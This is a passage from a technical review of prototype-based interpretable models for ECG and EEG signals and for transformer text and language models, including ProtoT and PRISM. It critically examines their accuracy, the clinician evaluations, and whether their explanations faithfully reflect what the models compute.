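Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that labelled every beat as normal would be right about 83% of the time. Recall is the share of a group's beats that the model labels correctly, and precision is the share of the beats it assigns to a group that belong there. Averaging either one over the five groups counts each group equally. The rarest group has 803 of the more than 109,000 beats, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point but average recall by up to 20 points.

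In the original study, ProSeNet found a larger share of the beats in each group, on average, than the LSTM did (higher recall), but its labels were correct less often (lower precision). In the rerun by Zhang and colleagues, ProSeNet instead had high precision and low recall. They trained the models without class weights because their ProSeNet often failed with them. Class weights make mistakes on rare groups count more, and using them raised SESM's recall by 2.8 points, so their absence may explain part of the reversal.

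ProSeNet's prototype 12 represents a junctional escape beat, a backup beat the heart produces when the normal one doesn't arrive. The prototype has a long flat line where the missing beat should be. Prototype 17 represents a premature contraction of the ventricles, with a strong spike and a long pause. These features are easy to spot once explained, but a layperson wouldn't know that the flat line matters more than, for example, the height of the next peak.

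Ming and Qu report that two independent cardiologists verified that the model had learned meaningful representations, but they don't say how many prototypes the cardiologists examined, what they were asked or whether they disagreed. The check supports the claim that some prototypes look like recognisable heartbeats, but it is not evidence that the cardiologists would have matched new heartbeats to the same prototypes.

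### Comparing signals of different timing and length

Two ECGs can contain the same abnormality at different times. If a model compared them point by point, a shift of a fraction of a second could make them look unrelated. Cutting a recording into single beats avoids much of this problem, but it removes patterns that span several beats.

Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, studied episodes of slow heart rate in premature infants. They handled timing by cutting the ECGs into 15-second clips with the event in the middle. Their model treats each clip as a picture and uses the encoder-decoder design of Li and colleagues, so it isn't recurrent. With ten prototypes and a penalty for prototypes that are too close together, it classified three levels of severity with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 92.1% without the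 penalty. Two of the prototypes for severe episodes usefully distinguished a gradual lengthening of the gaps between beats from a single long gap that appeared suddenly.

The clips can be centred only if a person or another program has already found the event. Gee and colleagues also discarded signals they considered too obscure even for an expert, which makes their data cleaner than a hospital's. No clinicians evaluated the prototypes. The decoded waveforms were clear when the model had few prototypes, but adding more to raise accuracy made them noisy. Gee and colleagues suggested that a recurrent network might fix this.

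Later clinical models mostly took the opposite approach. *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses three convolutional networks to assign up to 71 labels to ten-second ECGs. One network compares whole recordings to identify rhythms, another looks for local changes in the shape of the signal, and a third handles abnormalities that affect the entire recording. In the second network, each prototype covers about 0.94 seconds and slides along the recording, so it can match an abnormality wherever it occurs. The model averages each prototype's five highest similarity scores, which works for an abnormality that recurs with every beat but can lower the score of one that appears only once.

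ProtoECGNet had an average AUROC of 0.913 across all 71 labels, close to the 0.925 of a comparable network without prototypes. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random recording with a given diagnosis above a random one without it.

Another solution is dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses parts of two signals to find their best alignment before measuring the distance between them. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) uses it to select typical ECGs for each diagnosis. These serve as starting points for counterfactuals, which are altered signals that would receive a different diagnosis. The alignment helps when two beats have the same shape but different speeds, but it could hide the symptom when the symptom is the speed itself, as in Gee's infants.

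Recurrent networks handle sequences of unequal length more easily because they can compress two events or 500 amino acids into a vector of the same size. But Ming and Qu cut off proteins after 512 amino acids, so anything beyond that point could not affect the match. Convolutional models often require a fixed length. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) classified 50-second electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of brain activity) by encoding five ten-second pieces and joining the results into one vector. The model compares each piece only with the piece in the same position in a prototype, so it may miss a resemblance between an early burst in one recording and a late burst in another.

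*Predict and Interpret Health Risk using EHR through Typical Patients* (2023) applies prototypes to electronic health records and reports that comparison with typical patients works well for people with few visits. A match with a typical patient can fill gaps in a sparse record, but the added detail comes from the typical patient rather than the person's own history.

### Prototypes for rare diagnoses

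Many medical models reserve a fixed number of prototypes for each diagnosis so that common conditions don't take them all, but this doesn't add examples of rare ones. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) first learned 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled ECGs and then assigned 14 to each diagnosis. Projection replaced each assigned prototype with a match from a training recording that had the diagnosis.

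ProtoSSL worked with as few as 256 labelled recordings, and at that size it did better than models that had learned their prototypes from labels. But in the smallest training sets, many diagnoses had only one example. All 14 prototypes for such a diagnosis have to come from the same recording, so the user sees only one patient's heart activity, which may not be typical. Testing is also difficult because a few of ProtoECGNet's 71 labels had only one positive case in the test set.

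Even with enough data, several prototypes may repeat the same evidence. *ProtoTSNet* (2025) uses two prototypes for each of 15 hand movements, and for some movements both cover nearly the same fragment of the same training example. The repetition is easy to spot because the researchers redrew the recorded coordinates as paths in space, which anyone can compare. Recordings of heartbeats and brain waves can't be redrawn in such a familiar form.

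### What did clinicians make of the matches?

Sethi and colleagues asked a cardiologist and an internist to rate every ProtoECGNet prototype from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 for how well the prototypes represented their diagnoses and 4.48 for clarity. The internist's ratings averaged 3.59 and 4.73. The reviewers did not see new patients or the model's predictions, so the ratings don't measure whether the model matches patients to prototypes sensibly.

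Song and colleagues asked seven final-year medical students to judge prototypes and matches for 20 ECGs. The students judged 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for a model trained directly on labels. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches convincing, compared with 67.9% of the other model's. With seven participants, the reported p-value of 0.0156 is possible only if every student favoured ProtoSSL. Yet the model trained on labels was more accurate on that data set, with an AUROC of 0.900 against 0.881. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels may select patterns that separate the classes well but look less typical to people. The students saw only cases that both models had classified correctly, so the study didn't test how convincing a wrong match can look.

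An EEG study found an even larger mismatch between accuracy and resemblance. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, trained convolutional models to detect brief spikes that can indicate epilepsy. Four neurologists and a trainee specialist saw 100 EEGs, each with four possible matches in random order, and ranked the matches by similarity:

| Source of the match | Ranked most similar | Model's accuracy |
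|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN, which searches all training examples | 47.4% | 81.2% |
| Deep kNN, an older search method | 37.0% | 77.2% |
| Random EEG with the same label | 10.4% | not applicable |
| EEG-ProtoPNet, with a fixed set of prototypes | 5.2% | 80.2% |

The fixed prototypes came first only half as often as a random EEG with the right label, even though the model that used them was almost as accurate as the best one. They probably came first so rarely partly because a search through 12,411 training examples can find a much closer match than a short list can, but that doesn't explain why they did worse than random selection. However, nobody can inspect all 12,411 examples in advance, as they could a few dozen prototypes.

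Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. The eight specialists who labelled this data disagreed on about 81% of the EEGs. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the model to predict the share of specialists who saw a spike, and used only clear cases in the ranking test. Barnett and colleagues had the same problem with six patterns of brain activity, on which two raters agreed only 52% of the time. They restricted prototypes to recordings with at least 20 expert votes and added 15 prototypes for cases that fall between two classes. These additional prototypes let a user see when a recording resembles a known borderline case.

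Barnett and colleagues also measured whether their system improved people's diagnoses. Eight medical workers, none of them EEG experts, classified 100 recordings with and without assistance, two weeks apart and in different orders. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. But the assistance included a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities as well as a matching prototype, so participants could have improved by copying the highest bar without looking at the prototype.

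A third condition, with predictions but no prototypes, would separate the two effects. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, recommends this comparison and identifies only one study in its field that ran it with clinicians, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. In the EEG study, one participant commented that "the AI seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians still have to infer how much features such as peak height and spacing contributed to a match.

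## How are prototypes used in transformer text models?

Most of the text models described so far use recurrent or convolutional networks, but text models today are mostly transformers. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens (words or pieces of words) directly, whereas a recurrent network carries a summary from one token to the next. Most developers switched to transformers because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes it practical to pretrain large models on huge amounts of text. These pretrained models are usually more accurate.

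For classifiers, the change was simple, because a prototype layer can sit on top of any encoder. Models that generate text needed new designs.

### A pretrained transformer under the prototype layer

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built ProtoTEx, a text classifier based on the pretrained transformer BART. It follows the digit classifier of Li and colleagues. ProtoTEx encodes a sentence, measures the squared distance from the encoding to each of 20 prototypes, and passes the distances to a linear layer that scores the classes. The layer has no constant term, so the scores depend only on these distances. Training uses the same two loss terms as the digit classifier to keep prototypes and training examples close together. ProtoTEx omits the decoder because its error term made training unstable.

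The task was to detect propaganda in news sentences. Sentences without propaganda have little in common except its absence, so a typical example is hard to find. Das and colleagues therefore reserved one prototype for all of them and used the other 19 for propaganda. They alternated between two kinds of update, first moving the prototypes towards the training sentences and then adjusting the encoder and the linear layer.

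ProtoTEx and BART without prototypes both had a macro F1 score of 0.75. This score combines precision and recall and counts both classes equally. A simpler version of ProtoTEx without the special prototype scored only 0.62, but it also lacked the alternating updates, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

After training, ProtoTEx finds the training sentences closest to each prototype, and it displays those that belong to the prototypes nearest the input. It doesn't use projection, so the user sees sentences that resemble a prototype but don't match it exactly. The prototype nearest the input also may not be the one that affects the prediction most.

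In proto-lm, which Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour published in 2023, each class has its own prototypes. An attention layer combines the transformer's token vectors into one embedding for the text. Training pulls this embedding towards the prototypes of the correct class and pushes it away from those of other classes. A final layer computes class scores from the embedding's similarity to each prototype.

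### Several labels for one text

ProtoTEx and proto-lm both compare whole inputs with prototypes, so they can't show which part of a long review matched. Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoSiTex*, split each sentence at commas and semicolons and allow several labels per text. A hotel review can then count as being about both food and price. The model works in four steps:

1. A pretrained transformer, normally RoBERTa-Large, encodes each piece of the review.
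2. The model assigns each piece to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors.
3. Each prototype gathers information from all the pieces through attention, and a small network turns the result into a score for every label.
4. Each piece takes the label scores of its prototype. The model adds the scores up over each sentence and then over the review, capping every total at 1.

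The third step makes ProtoSiTex's explanation less complete than ProSeNet's. In ProSeNet, the prototype "service is really slow" has the same weight for "negative" whatever the new review contains. In ProtoSiTex, a prototype's label scores depend on the rest of the review, so the same match can count towards different labels in different reviews. Nareti and colleagues call the model "semi-interpretable" for this kind of reason.

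They tested it on 3,002 hotel reviews with eight possible labels, and also replaced RoBERTa-Large with other encoders. These are the macro F1 scores with and without the prototypes:

| Encoder | Encoder alone | ProtoSiTex |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| XLNet | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| ELECTRA | 86.8% | 84.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 84.1% | 78.5% |
| Nomic Embed Text V2 | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.3% | 76.8% |

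The prototypes in ProtoSiTex did not lower the score with RoBERTa-Large, but they lowered it by 1.7 to 5.6 points with the other encoders. The model may have been tuned mainly for RoBERTa-Large. On IMDB film reviews, ProtoSiTex reached 96.6%, slightly more than the 96.3% of RoBERTa-Large alone.

The paper also reports large gains over earlier prototype models, but some of its reruns of those models seem to have failed. ProSeNet and ProtoLens have identical scores on the hotel reviews, including a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. A model that gave all eight labels to every review would get scores like these. On tweets with four possible emotions, proto-lm's accuracy was 22%, which is worse than guessing.

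ProtoSiTex still makes mistakes that come from matching small pieces. It classified "i love ur angry comments" as anger, apparently because of one strong word. It also labeled a comment about a spacious room with a view of the falls only as rooms and missed location, because the comment contains no comma and the model had to match all of it to one prototype.

### Prototypes in place of attention

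Unlike a classifier, which chooses among a few labels, a language model has to score every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, each time it adds one to a text. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) use prototypes in such a model to control how information moves between tokens. Their model, ProtoT, replaces self-attention with 32 prototypes in each layer, each with a channel that stores information from earlier tokens.

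To process token i, a layer first works out how strongly each earlier token j wrote to channel k:

write_(j,k) = softmax over the channels of (x_j · P_k / τ_w)

Here x_j is the token's vector, P_k is the prototype and τ_w is a learned temperature. A token writes most to the channels whose prototypes it resembles. Each channel then holds a weighted average of the earlier tokens:

memory_k = sum of β_k^(i−j) write_(j,k) V(x_j) / sum of β_k^(i−j) write_(j,k)

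Both sums cover all tokens before i, and V is a learned linear map. The number β_k lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of older tokens. Finally, the current token reads from the channels:

read_(i,k) = softmax over the channels of (W(x_i) · P_k / τ_r)

output_i = U(read_(i,1) memory_1 + … + read_(i,32) memory_32)

U and W are further linear maps, and τ_r is another temperature.

Each prototype learns its own β_k, so the channels cover different time scales. With β_k at 0.95, a token's weight halves about every 13.5 steps. One prototype with a half-life of 5 tokens responds to phrases such as "in the" and "of the", while another with a half-life of 12 responds to changes described as "from … to …". But across prototypes, half-life correlates only weakly (−0.22) with how repetitive the most activating tokens are.

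### Is this a running state?

ProtoT does carry a running state. A layer doesn't need to revisit earlier tokens, because it can store the top and bottom sums of each average and update them:

top_k ← β_k (top_k + write_k V(x))

bottom_k ← β_k (bottom_k + write_k)

Here x is the latest token to enter the memory. The computation needed to generate each token therefore stays constant as the text gets longer, as in a recurrent network, whereas with self-attention it grows. The larger of the two main versions has 12 layers, and its state contains about 8,200 numbers per layer, or nearly 100,000 in total.

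The update is much simpler than an LSTM's, though. An LSTM sets its gates using both the previous hidden state and the current token. In a ProtoT layer, the write strength depends only on the token's vector, and β_k is fixed after training, so the layer can't erase something in response to what a channel already contains. But the vectors in higher layers include information about earlier text, so the model as a whole is more flexible than any one layer.

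The centroids in a state-regularized network determine which values the hidden state can take, whereas ProtoT's prototypes determine where information goes. The stored averages can take almost any value, so one cannot extract a finite automaton from the 32 channels.

Yordanov and colleagues found that ProtoT, whose state has a fixed size, copes poorly with longer contexts unless the model also gets larger. Widening the vectors helped more than adding prototypes or layers, which suggests that the channels run out of capacity.

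The 12-layer version was compared with three models of the same width and depth, all trained on a dataset of about 250 million tokens. Mamba and DeltaNet also carry a fixed-size state. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. GLUE is a set of language tasks, and the Elo ratings come from another model's judgments of generated texts.

| Model | Perplexity | GLUE | Elo |
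|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (LLaMA design) | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

ProtoT is clearly behind the transformer on perplexity and GLUE. Its higher Elo rating corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons, a modest lead that depends on a judge model's preferences. The models are also very small by current standards. The 6-layer ProtoT has 12.2 million parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the design would perform at a useful size.

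### What do ProtoT's channels respond to?

ProtoT does not tie its prototypes to real texts during training, and it has no projection step. To find out what the prototypes mean, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten validation texts that most activated each one and asked GPT-5.1 to name their main theme. One prototype in the lowest layer responds to negative contractions such as "don't" and "can't". A prototype in a middle layer, whose ten texts covered seven unrelated themes, got the vague label "educational or expository texts".

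GPT-5.1 also rated how clearly the main theme stood out, on a scale from 1 to 10. ProtoT's prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary transformer's attention heads and 3.2 for random groups of ten sentences. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the transformer's vectors into more readable parts, averaged up to 5.9. So the prototypes are somewhat easier to name than the alternatives, but the average prototype still had almost four unrelated themes.

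The researchers then tested whether the prototypes function as labeled. They blocked all writing to the channel of a "female" prototype and measured the change in the probability of the word "women", then did the same with a "male" prototype. The changes are relative, so −16.6% means that a probability of 3.21% fell to 2.68%.

| Subject of the sentence | Original probability | "Female" channel blocked | "Male" channel blocked |
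|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities in sport | 3.21% | −16.6% | +17.0% |
| Science and technology | 4.24% | +1.4% | +7.1% |
| Protection from violence | 13.54% | −2.3% | −1.0% |
| Leadership roles | 10.14% | +3.5% | +2.2% |
| Climate change | 11.87% | −1.7% | −2.6% |

The paper highlights the first row and describes the edits as "highly surgical". But the researchers had picked the sentence in that row because it activated the "female" prototype more than any other in their data. In the remaining sentences, the effect is small and sometimes the opposite of what was expected. The evidence for a "New Zealand" prototype is better, because blocking its channel lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, by 10% on average and 21.5% at most.

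Results for "COVID" were erratic. Blocking a pandemic-related prototype in one of three trained models lowered the word's probability by 22% in one sentence and raised it by 27% in another. The paper's summary reports an average change of −4.5%, but this average uses the most negative result across the three models for each sentence, which exaggerates the effect.

Blocking a channel usually changed overall perplexity by less than 1%. Such limited damage is useful for editing, but it would also be expected if most individual channels matter little. The labels seem to describe what activates a prototype better than they predict what happens without it.

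### Prototypes that add up to word scores

In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept the transformer's attention and put prototypes at the output. Their model, PRISM, is closer to ProSeNet because anyone can inspect each prototype's contribution to the scores.

An ordinary transformer multiplies its final vector z by a table of weights W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Copying ProSeNet's final layer would require a separate weight for each prototype-token pair. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000, that is more than 800 million weights. PRISM avoids this by using prototypes that are vectors of the same kind as z, so they can share W.

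At each position, the model calculates the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero, and keeps only the highest few. These are the activations a_i. It then splits z into a part that the active prototypes account for and a residual r:

z = a_1 p_1 + a_2 p_2 + … + r

Multiplying both sides by W gives the token scores:

Wz = a_1(Wp_1) + a_2(Wp_2) + … + Wr

Wp_i is a fixed list of token scores for prototype i, and that prototype's activation scales the whole list up or down. For example, a small PRISM model had to continue a children's story that says a broken thing "can be fixed with a little". One active prototype mainly raised the score of "bit", another raised "help" and "work", and a third raised "love", "care" and "creativity".

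This arithmetic is exact, but it would be exact for any set of vectors, because the residual always makes up the difference. The left-hand side, Wz, is what an ordinary transformer computes. Replacing every prototype in PRISM with a random vector after training would therefore leave the predictions unchanged, provided that the model recalculated the residual. In ProSeNet, by contrast, the prediction has to go through the prototypes. The quality of PRISM's explanation depends on how well training makes the prototypes meaningful and the residual small.

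Training minimises the usual prediction error, the size of the residual, and two clustering terms like those of Li and colleagues, applied to prototypes and token vectors. PRISM has no projection step. Ley and colleagues argue that a prototype should represent a group of similar contexts, because many different tokens can follow the same context.

On simple children's stories, removing the residual from the sum raised perplexity from 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototypes instead raised it to more than 11,000. The prototypes contribute most of the prediction, but the residual also matters.

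This test doesn't show that the prototypes are readable. A version trained without the clustering terms gave almost the same result, but its vectors were far from any real token vector. When this version predicted "cake", the vector that contributed most favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With clustering, the top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter". The clustering terms raised the prediction error only slightly.

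The prototype structure is hard to add after training. When the researchers attached prototypes to an already trained transformer, the average similarity between a prototype and its nearest token vector reached at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the whole model together.

PRISM was then trained at four sizes on 10 billion tokens of web text and compared with ordinary transformers. Accuracy is averaged over seven question-answering and reasoning tests.

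| Parameters | Transformer, perplexity | PRISM, perplexity | Transformer, accuracy | PRISM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.5 | 23.6 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
| 350 million | 17.8 | 20.2 | 46.2% | 44.9% |
| 760 million | 16.2 | 18.4 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion | 15.2 | 16.0 | 48.9% | 49.0% |

The gap in accuracy disappears at the largest size, but this may be because that model also had twice as many prototypes and activated 32 of them at a time instead of 256. On a different collection of text, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM was again 2.4 points behind the transformer after 10 billion tokens, and it needed 50 billion to match the transformer's 10-billion-token result. The prototypes add only 1.7% more parameters and slow training by less than 3%.

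### Boosting and suppressing prototypes

Because the contributions add up, a developer can change a prediction by scaling some of them. Ley and colleagues froze the largest model and trained a small controller for each of four multiple-choice tests, using practice questions from that test. The controller adjusts an answer's score according to which prototypes are active. On a question about what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the controller changed the answer from "white light" to "heat" by weakening a prototype for colours and strengthening others for electricity and heat.

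With PRISM, average accuracy across four tests rose from 40.6% to 43.3%, while a similar controller using sparse autoencoder features reached only 40.9%. More than half of PRISM's total gain came from ARC Easy, where accuracy rose by 6.4 points. The average gain on the other three tests was 1.5 points.

The largest intervention was an attempt to remove sexual content. The researchers used a keyword list to find 86 relevant prototypes and changed the token scores at every step:

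new scores = Wz + α × (sum of the flagged prototypes' contributions)

Setting α to −1 would remove the contributions. The researchers used −5, which removes them and then subtracts the same amount four more times, pushing the model away from the associated words. They also counted flagged prototypes that were too weak to be among the active ones. The experiment therefore shows that the prototypes can steer the model, but not how much of the original behaviour depended on them.

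Suppression worked well as a steering method. The model generated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without, from prompts designed to produce sexual content. Another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and writing quality. Suppression lowered the average sexual content rating from 0.67 to 0.15, and from 2 to 0.14 in the 555 worst cases. Writing quality stayed at about 1.

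Suppression was less precise than these averages suggest. Of the 17,170 texts that originally had little or no sexual content, 12% got a higher rating with suppression. The keyword list also flagged prototypes that concern gender in general. One of them favours "woman", "girl", "female" and "transgender" as well as "sex", so suppressing it could make the model avoid harmless subjects. Comparing this method with suppressing the same words directly would show whether the prototypes add anything to a word list.

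### From training examples to written labels

The classifiers and the generators give users quite different things to look at:

| Model | What the user sees | What ties the prototype to real text |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | The closest training sentences | Training terms |
| ProtoSiTex | The closest training pieces, summarised by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training terms |
| ProtoT | A theme named by GPT-5.1 from ten validation texts | Nothing |
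| PRISM | A label written by Claude Sonnet 4, the highest-scoring tokens and the closest training contexts | Training terms |

When a prototype is shown as a training sentence, users can judge for themselves how closely it resembles the input. A label is quicker to read and may be the only practical option for a model with 16,384 prototypes, but it is a second model's guess about what several texts have in common. Neither ProtoT nor PRISM uses the labels in its calculations, so a wrong label would not change any prediction, and users would have no warning that it was wrong.

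Yordanov and colleagues warn against trusting their prototype labels too much. GPT-5.1 used the same ten texts to name each theme and to rate it. Even in random groups of sentences, it found a theme that covered about four in ten sentences. A stricter test would check whether a label can be used to predict which new texts activate the prototype.

PRISM's explanations keep more of the original idea, because users can compare a prototype's label with real training contexts and with the tokens the prototype favours. Ley and colleagues distinguish their prototypes from ProtoT's on these grounds. But a nearby training context is not necessarily the reason the model learned a pattern. The prototype labelled "year numbers" favours "1945" and "1941", and the text retrieved for it mentions America entering the Second World War. Thousands of other texts could have taught the model the same thing. Testing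 whether a particular text mattered would require retraining the model without it, which the researchers leave for future work.

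## Where can a prototype explanation depart from the model's computation?

The written labels in ProtoT and PRISM can be wrong without affecting any prediction. Simpler prototype classifiers can also show users something other than what they compute. Each explanation depends on four links, and at each one the user may draw a wrong conclusion:

| Link | What the user may wrongly assume |
|---|---|
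| Input to embedding | The encoder relied on the words that a person would notice |
| Embedding to similarity score | A high score means a resemblance that a person would recognise |
| Prototype vector to displayed text | The model compared the input with the text on the screen |
| Similarity score to output | The prototype at the top of the list mattered most |

The displayed text and the final layer are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the model can compare the vectors and redo the arithmetic. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* for the transformer classifiers ProtoTEx, proto-lm and ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical text. The four researchers, three of whom had created proto-lm, found that ProtoTEx and proto-lm choose which prototypes to display by similarity alone, and that none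 of the three models uses the displayed texts in its calculation.

### The closest prototype may not matter most

Ranking by similarity ignores the weights, so a fairly distant prototype with a large weight can contribute more than the closest one.

ProSeNet's published explanations have the same problem. Ming and Qu show how the model classified a restaurant review that praises the food, the cleanliness, the staff and the atmosphere. The prototypes appear in order of similarity, each with its weight, and multiplying the two numbers gives the contributions:

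| Prototype, in the published order | Similarity score | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent food, nice decor, amazing salmon | 0.86 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Great food, service and views | 0.68 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| Great food, great service, unbelievable Vietnamese rolls | 0.50 | 2.82 | 1.41 |

The last prototype in the list contributed the most. A careful reader could work this out from the printed numbers, but the order suggests that it contributed the least.

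The list is also incomplete. The three contributions add up to 3.61, which alone would give a probability of 97%. The published probability is 1.00, so it must be at least 99.5% before rounding, which requires a lead of about 5.3 over the other class. Nearly a third of the lead must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely the rest of the model's roughly 80 effective prototypes. Sorting the list by contribution and adding a line for "all other prototypes" would fix both problems without retraining the model.

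*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which PIP-Net, an image classifier with nonnegative weights, misclassified a photograph of a fish crow as a raven because of its weights. The most similar prototype showed feathers and correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar prototype, which showed a hooked beak and indicated a raven, had a larger weight.

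Saralajew and colleagues object that such weights break the principle that the most similar prototypes should determine the class, but this principle seems too strict. A doctor may reasonably give a faint sign of a rare disease more weight than an obvious cough, and unequal weights in a classifier can be just as reasonable. The explanation is unfaithful only if it presents the most similar prototype as the most important one.

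### Evidence against a class

Koulogeorge and colleagues propose a repair called Faithful Alignment. Its first part ranks prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class and allows only positive weights in the final layer. With negative weights, a model may choose a class mainly by ruling out the others, so no single prototype stands out as the reason.

ProSeNet has always used nonnegative weights, but a prototype can still be evidence against a class, because softmax depends on the differences between class scores. Different weights can therefore give the same probabilities but rank the prototypes differently. Suppose a prototype has a weight of 0.5 for "positive" and −1.5 for "negative". Adding 1.5 to both weights leaves every probability unchanged but makes the prototype's contribution to "positive" four times as large, so it may move to the top of the list of prototypes.

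The difference between a prototype's contributions to two classes is a better measure, because it stays the same when the weights shift together. In a two-class ProSeNet, the sparsity term normally leaves each prototype with only one nonzero weight, so the contribution and the difference are the same size. With more classes they can diverge. Imagine a model that predicts four stars for a review, with five stars as the runner-up:

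| Prototype | Contribution to four stars | Contribution to five stars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food was great | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Good, but a bit pricey | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Faithful Alignment would rank "The food was great" first, even though that prototype hardly helps to separate four stars from five. The model chose four stars mainly because of the prototype "Good, but a bit pricey".

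A list of supporting prototypes also leaves out any evidence for the other classes. Every prototype in ProSeNet's two published review explanations supports the predicted class. The pizza review, for example, says the pizza is good, which may well have matched some positive prototypes, but a user can't see whether it did or how close the decision was.

ProtoTEx's final layer receives distances instead of similarity scores. If every weight is positive, a class's score rises as the input moves away from the prototypes, so the largest contribution may come from a prototype that the input barely resembles. Citing that prototype can still be a correct account of the arithmetic, but presenting it as a similar case would mislead the user. The explanation would have to be, for example, that the input was classified as positive because it is unlike a particular complaint.

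Constraints that make weights easier to read can also reduce accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues trained a version of PIP-Net in which each class's weights had to be nonnegative and add up to 1. It identified only 28.6% of birds correctly. A version that could also count the absence of a feature as evidence reached 87.8%, and the researchers credit the improvement to this negative reasoning. But the ordinary PIP-Net reached 84.3% with nonnegative weights and no negative reasoning, so the requirement that the weights add up to 1 must explain much of the loss, perhaps because it made the model harder to train.

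### The displayed text may not be the prototype

ProtoTEx and proto-lm don't use projection, so the text they display for a prototype is only its nearest training example. Koulogeorge and colleagues call the distance between a prototype and the embedding of its displayed text the faithfulness gap. They measured it on a data set of film reviews and another of texts about cancer, and it was greater than zero for every prototype in both models.

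The distance between a prototype and the embedding of its displayed text shows that the two are not identical, but its size is hard to interpret. A distance of 0.5 could be trivial or serious, depending on whether the other training texts are 20 away or 0.6 away. A more informative test would be to replace each prototype with the embedding of its displayed text and count how many predictions change.

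*Proto-lm* (2023) reported a test of faithfulness in which removing the prototypes most similar to an input lowered the model's confidence, while removing the least similar ones had relatively little effect. Koulogeorge and colleagues reject this result because the test removed the prototype vectors and never involved the displayed texts. The test shows that the model uses its prototypes, but not that the displayed texts represent them accurately.

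The second part of Faithful Alignment is projection after training, the step that ProtoPNet and ProSeNet already had. It closes the gap completely.

PRISM also lacks projection, so a gap remains between its prototypes and their nearest token vectors. Ley and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.94 to 1.00 between the two in their larger models. For two vectors of equal length, even a cosine similarity of 0.94 corresponds to a distance of about 35% of that length. Ley and colleagues intend each prototype to stand for a group of contexts, so showing several of these contexts is more accurate than showing only the nearest one.

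ProSeNet largely avoids this fault, but the match is exact only if training ends with a projection. Ming and Qu trained for 24 epochs on fault logs, 40 on proteins and 36 on heartbeats. These are all multiples of the four-epoch interval between projections, so training may have ended with a projection, but the paper doesn't give the exact timing.

The published display also includes words that the model doesn't use. Ming and Qu print the whole training review, with the simplified prototype in capitals. The review behind the salmon prototype describes the restaurant as "a little pricey", but these words are in lower case, so they aren't part of the prototype. A reader who misses this convention might think the model had matched a mixed review.

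Finally, the researchers coloured the matching phrases by hand in the examples that compare prototypes with similar reviews. The model produces only one similarity score for each pair, so the colours show which phrases seemed similar to the researchers.

### What does the repair cost?

Koulogeorge and colleagues tested Faithful Alignment on five tasks with up to five pretrained encoders. SST-2 and SST-5 classify film reviews into two and five classes. QNLI and RTE ask whether one text answers or implies another, and HoC sorts texts about cancer into 11 classes. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

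| Model | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | +9.7 (BERT on HoC) | −5.5 (RoBERTa on SST-5) |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | +2.3 (RoBERTa on SST-5) | −14.5 (BART on RTE) |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | +4.3 (BART on RTE) | −4.1 (BART on SST-5) |

Recalculating the averages from the individual results gives −3.1 for ProtoTEx and +0.7 for ProtoPatient, so the published figures are slightly off.

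On average, the repair does not compromise performance for proto-lm and ProtoPatient, as the paper's abstract claims. The claim does not hold for ProtoTEx, whose accuracy fell in 16 of 23 comparisons. On RTE, a two-class task, ProtoTEx's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with BART, from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT, and from 60.0% to 52.7% with RoBERTa. The BERT and RoBERTa results are little better than guessing. With the encoders ELECTRA and Llama 2, accuracy on RTE changed by no more than one point.

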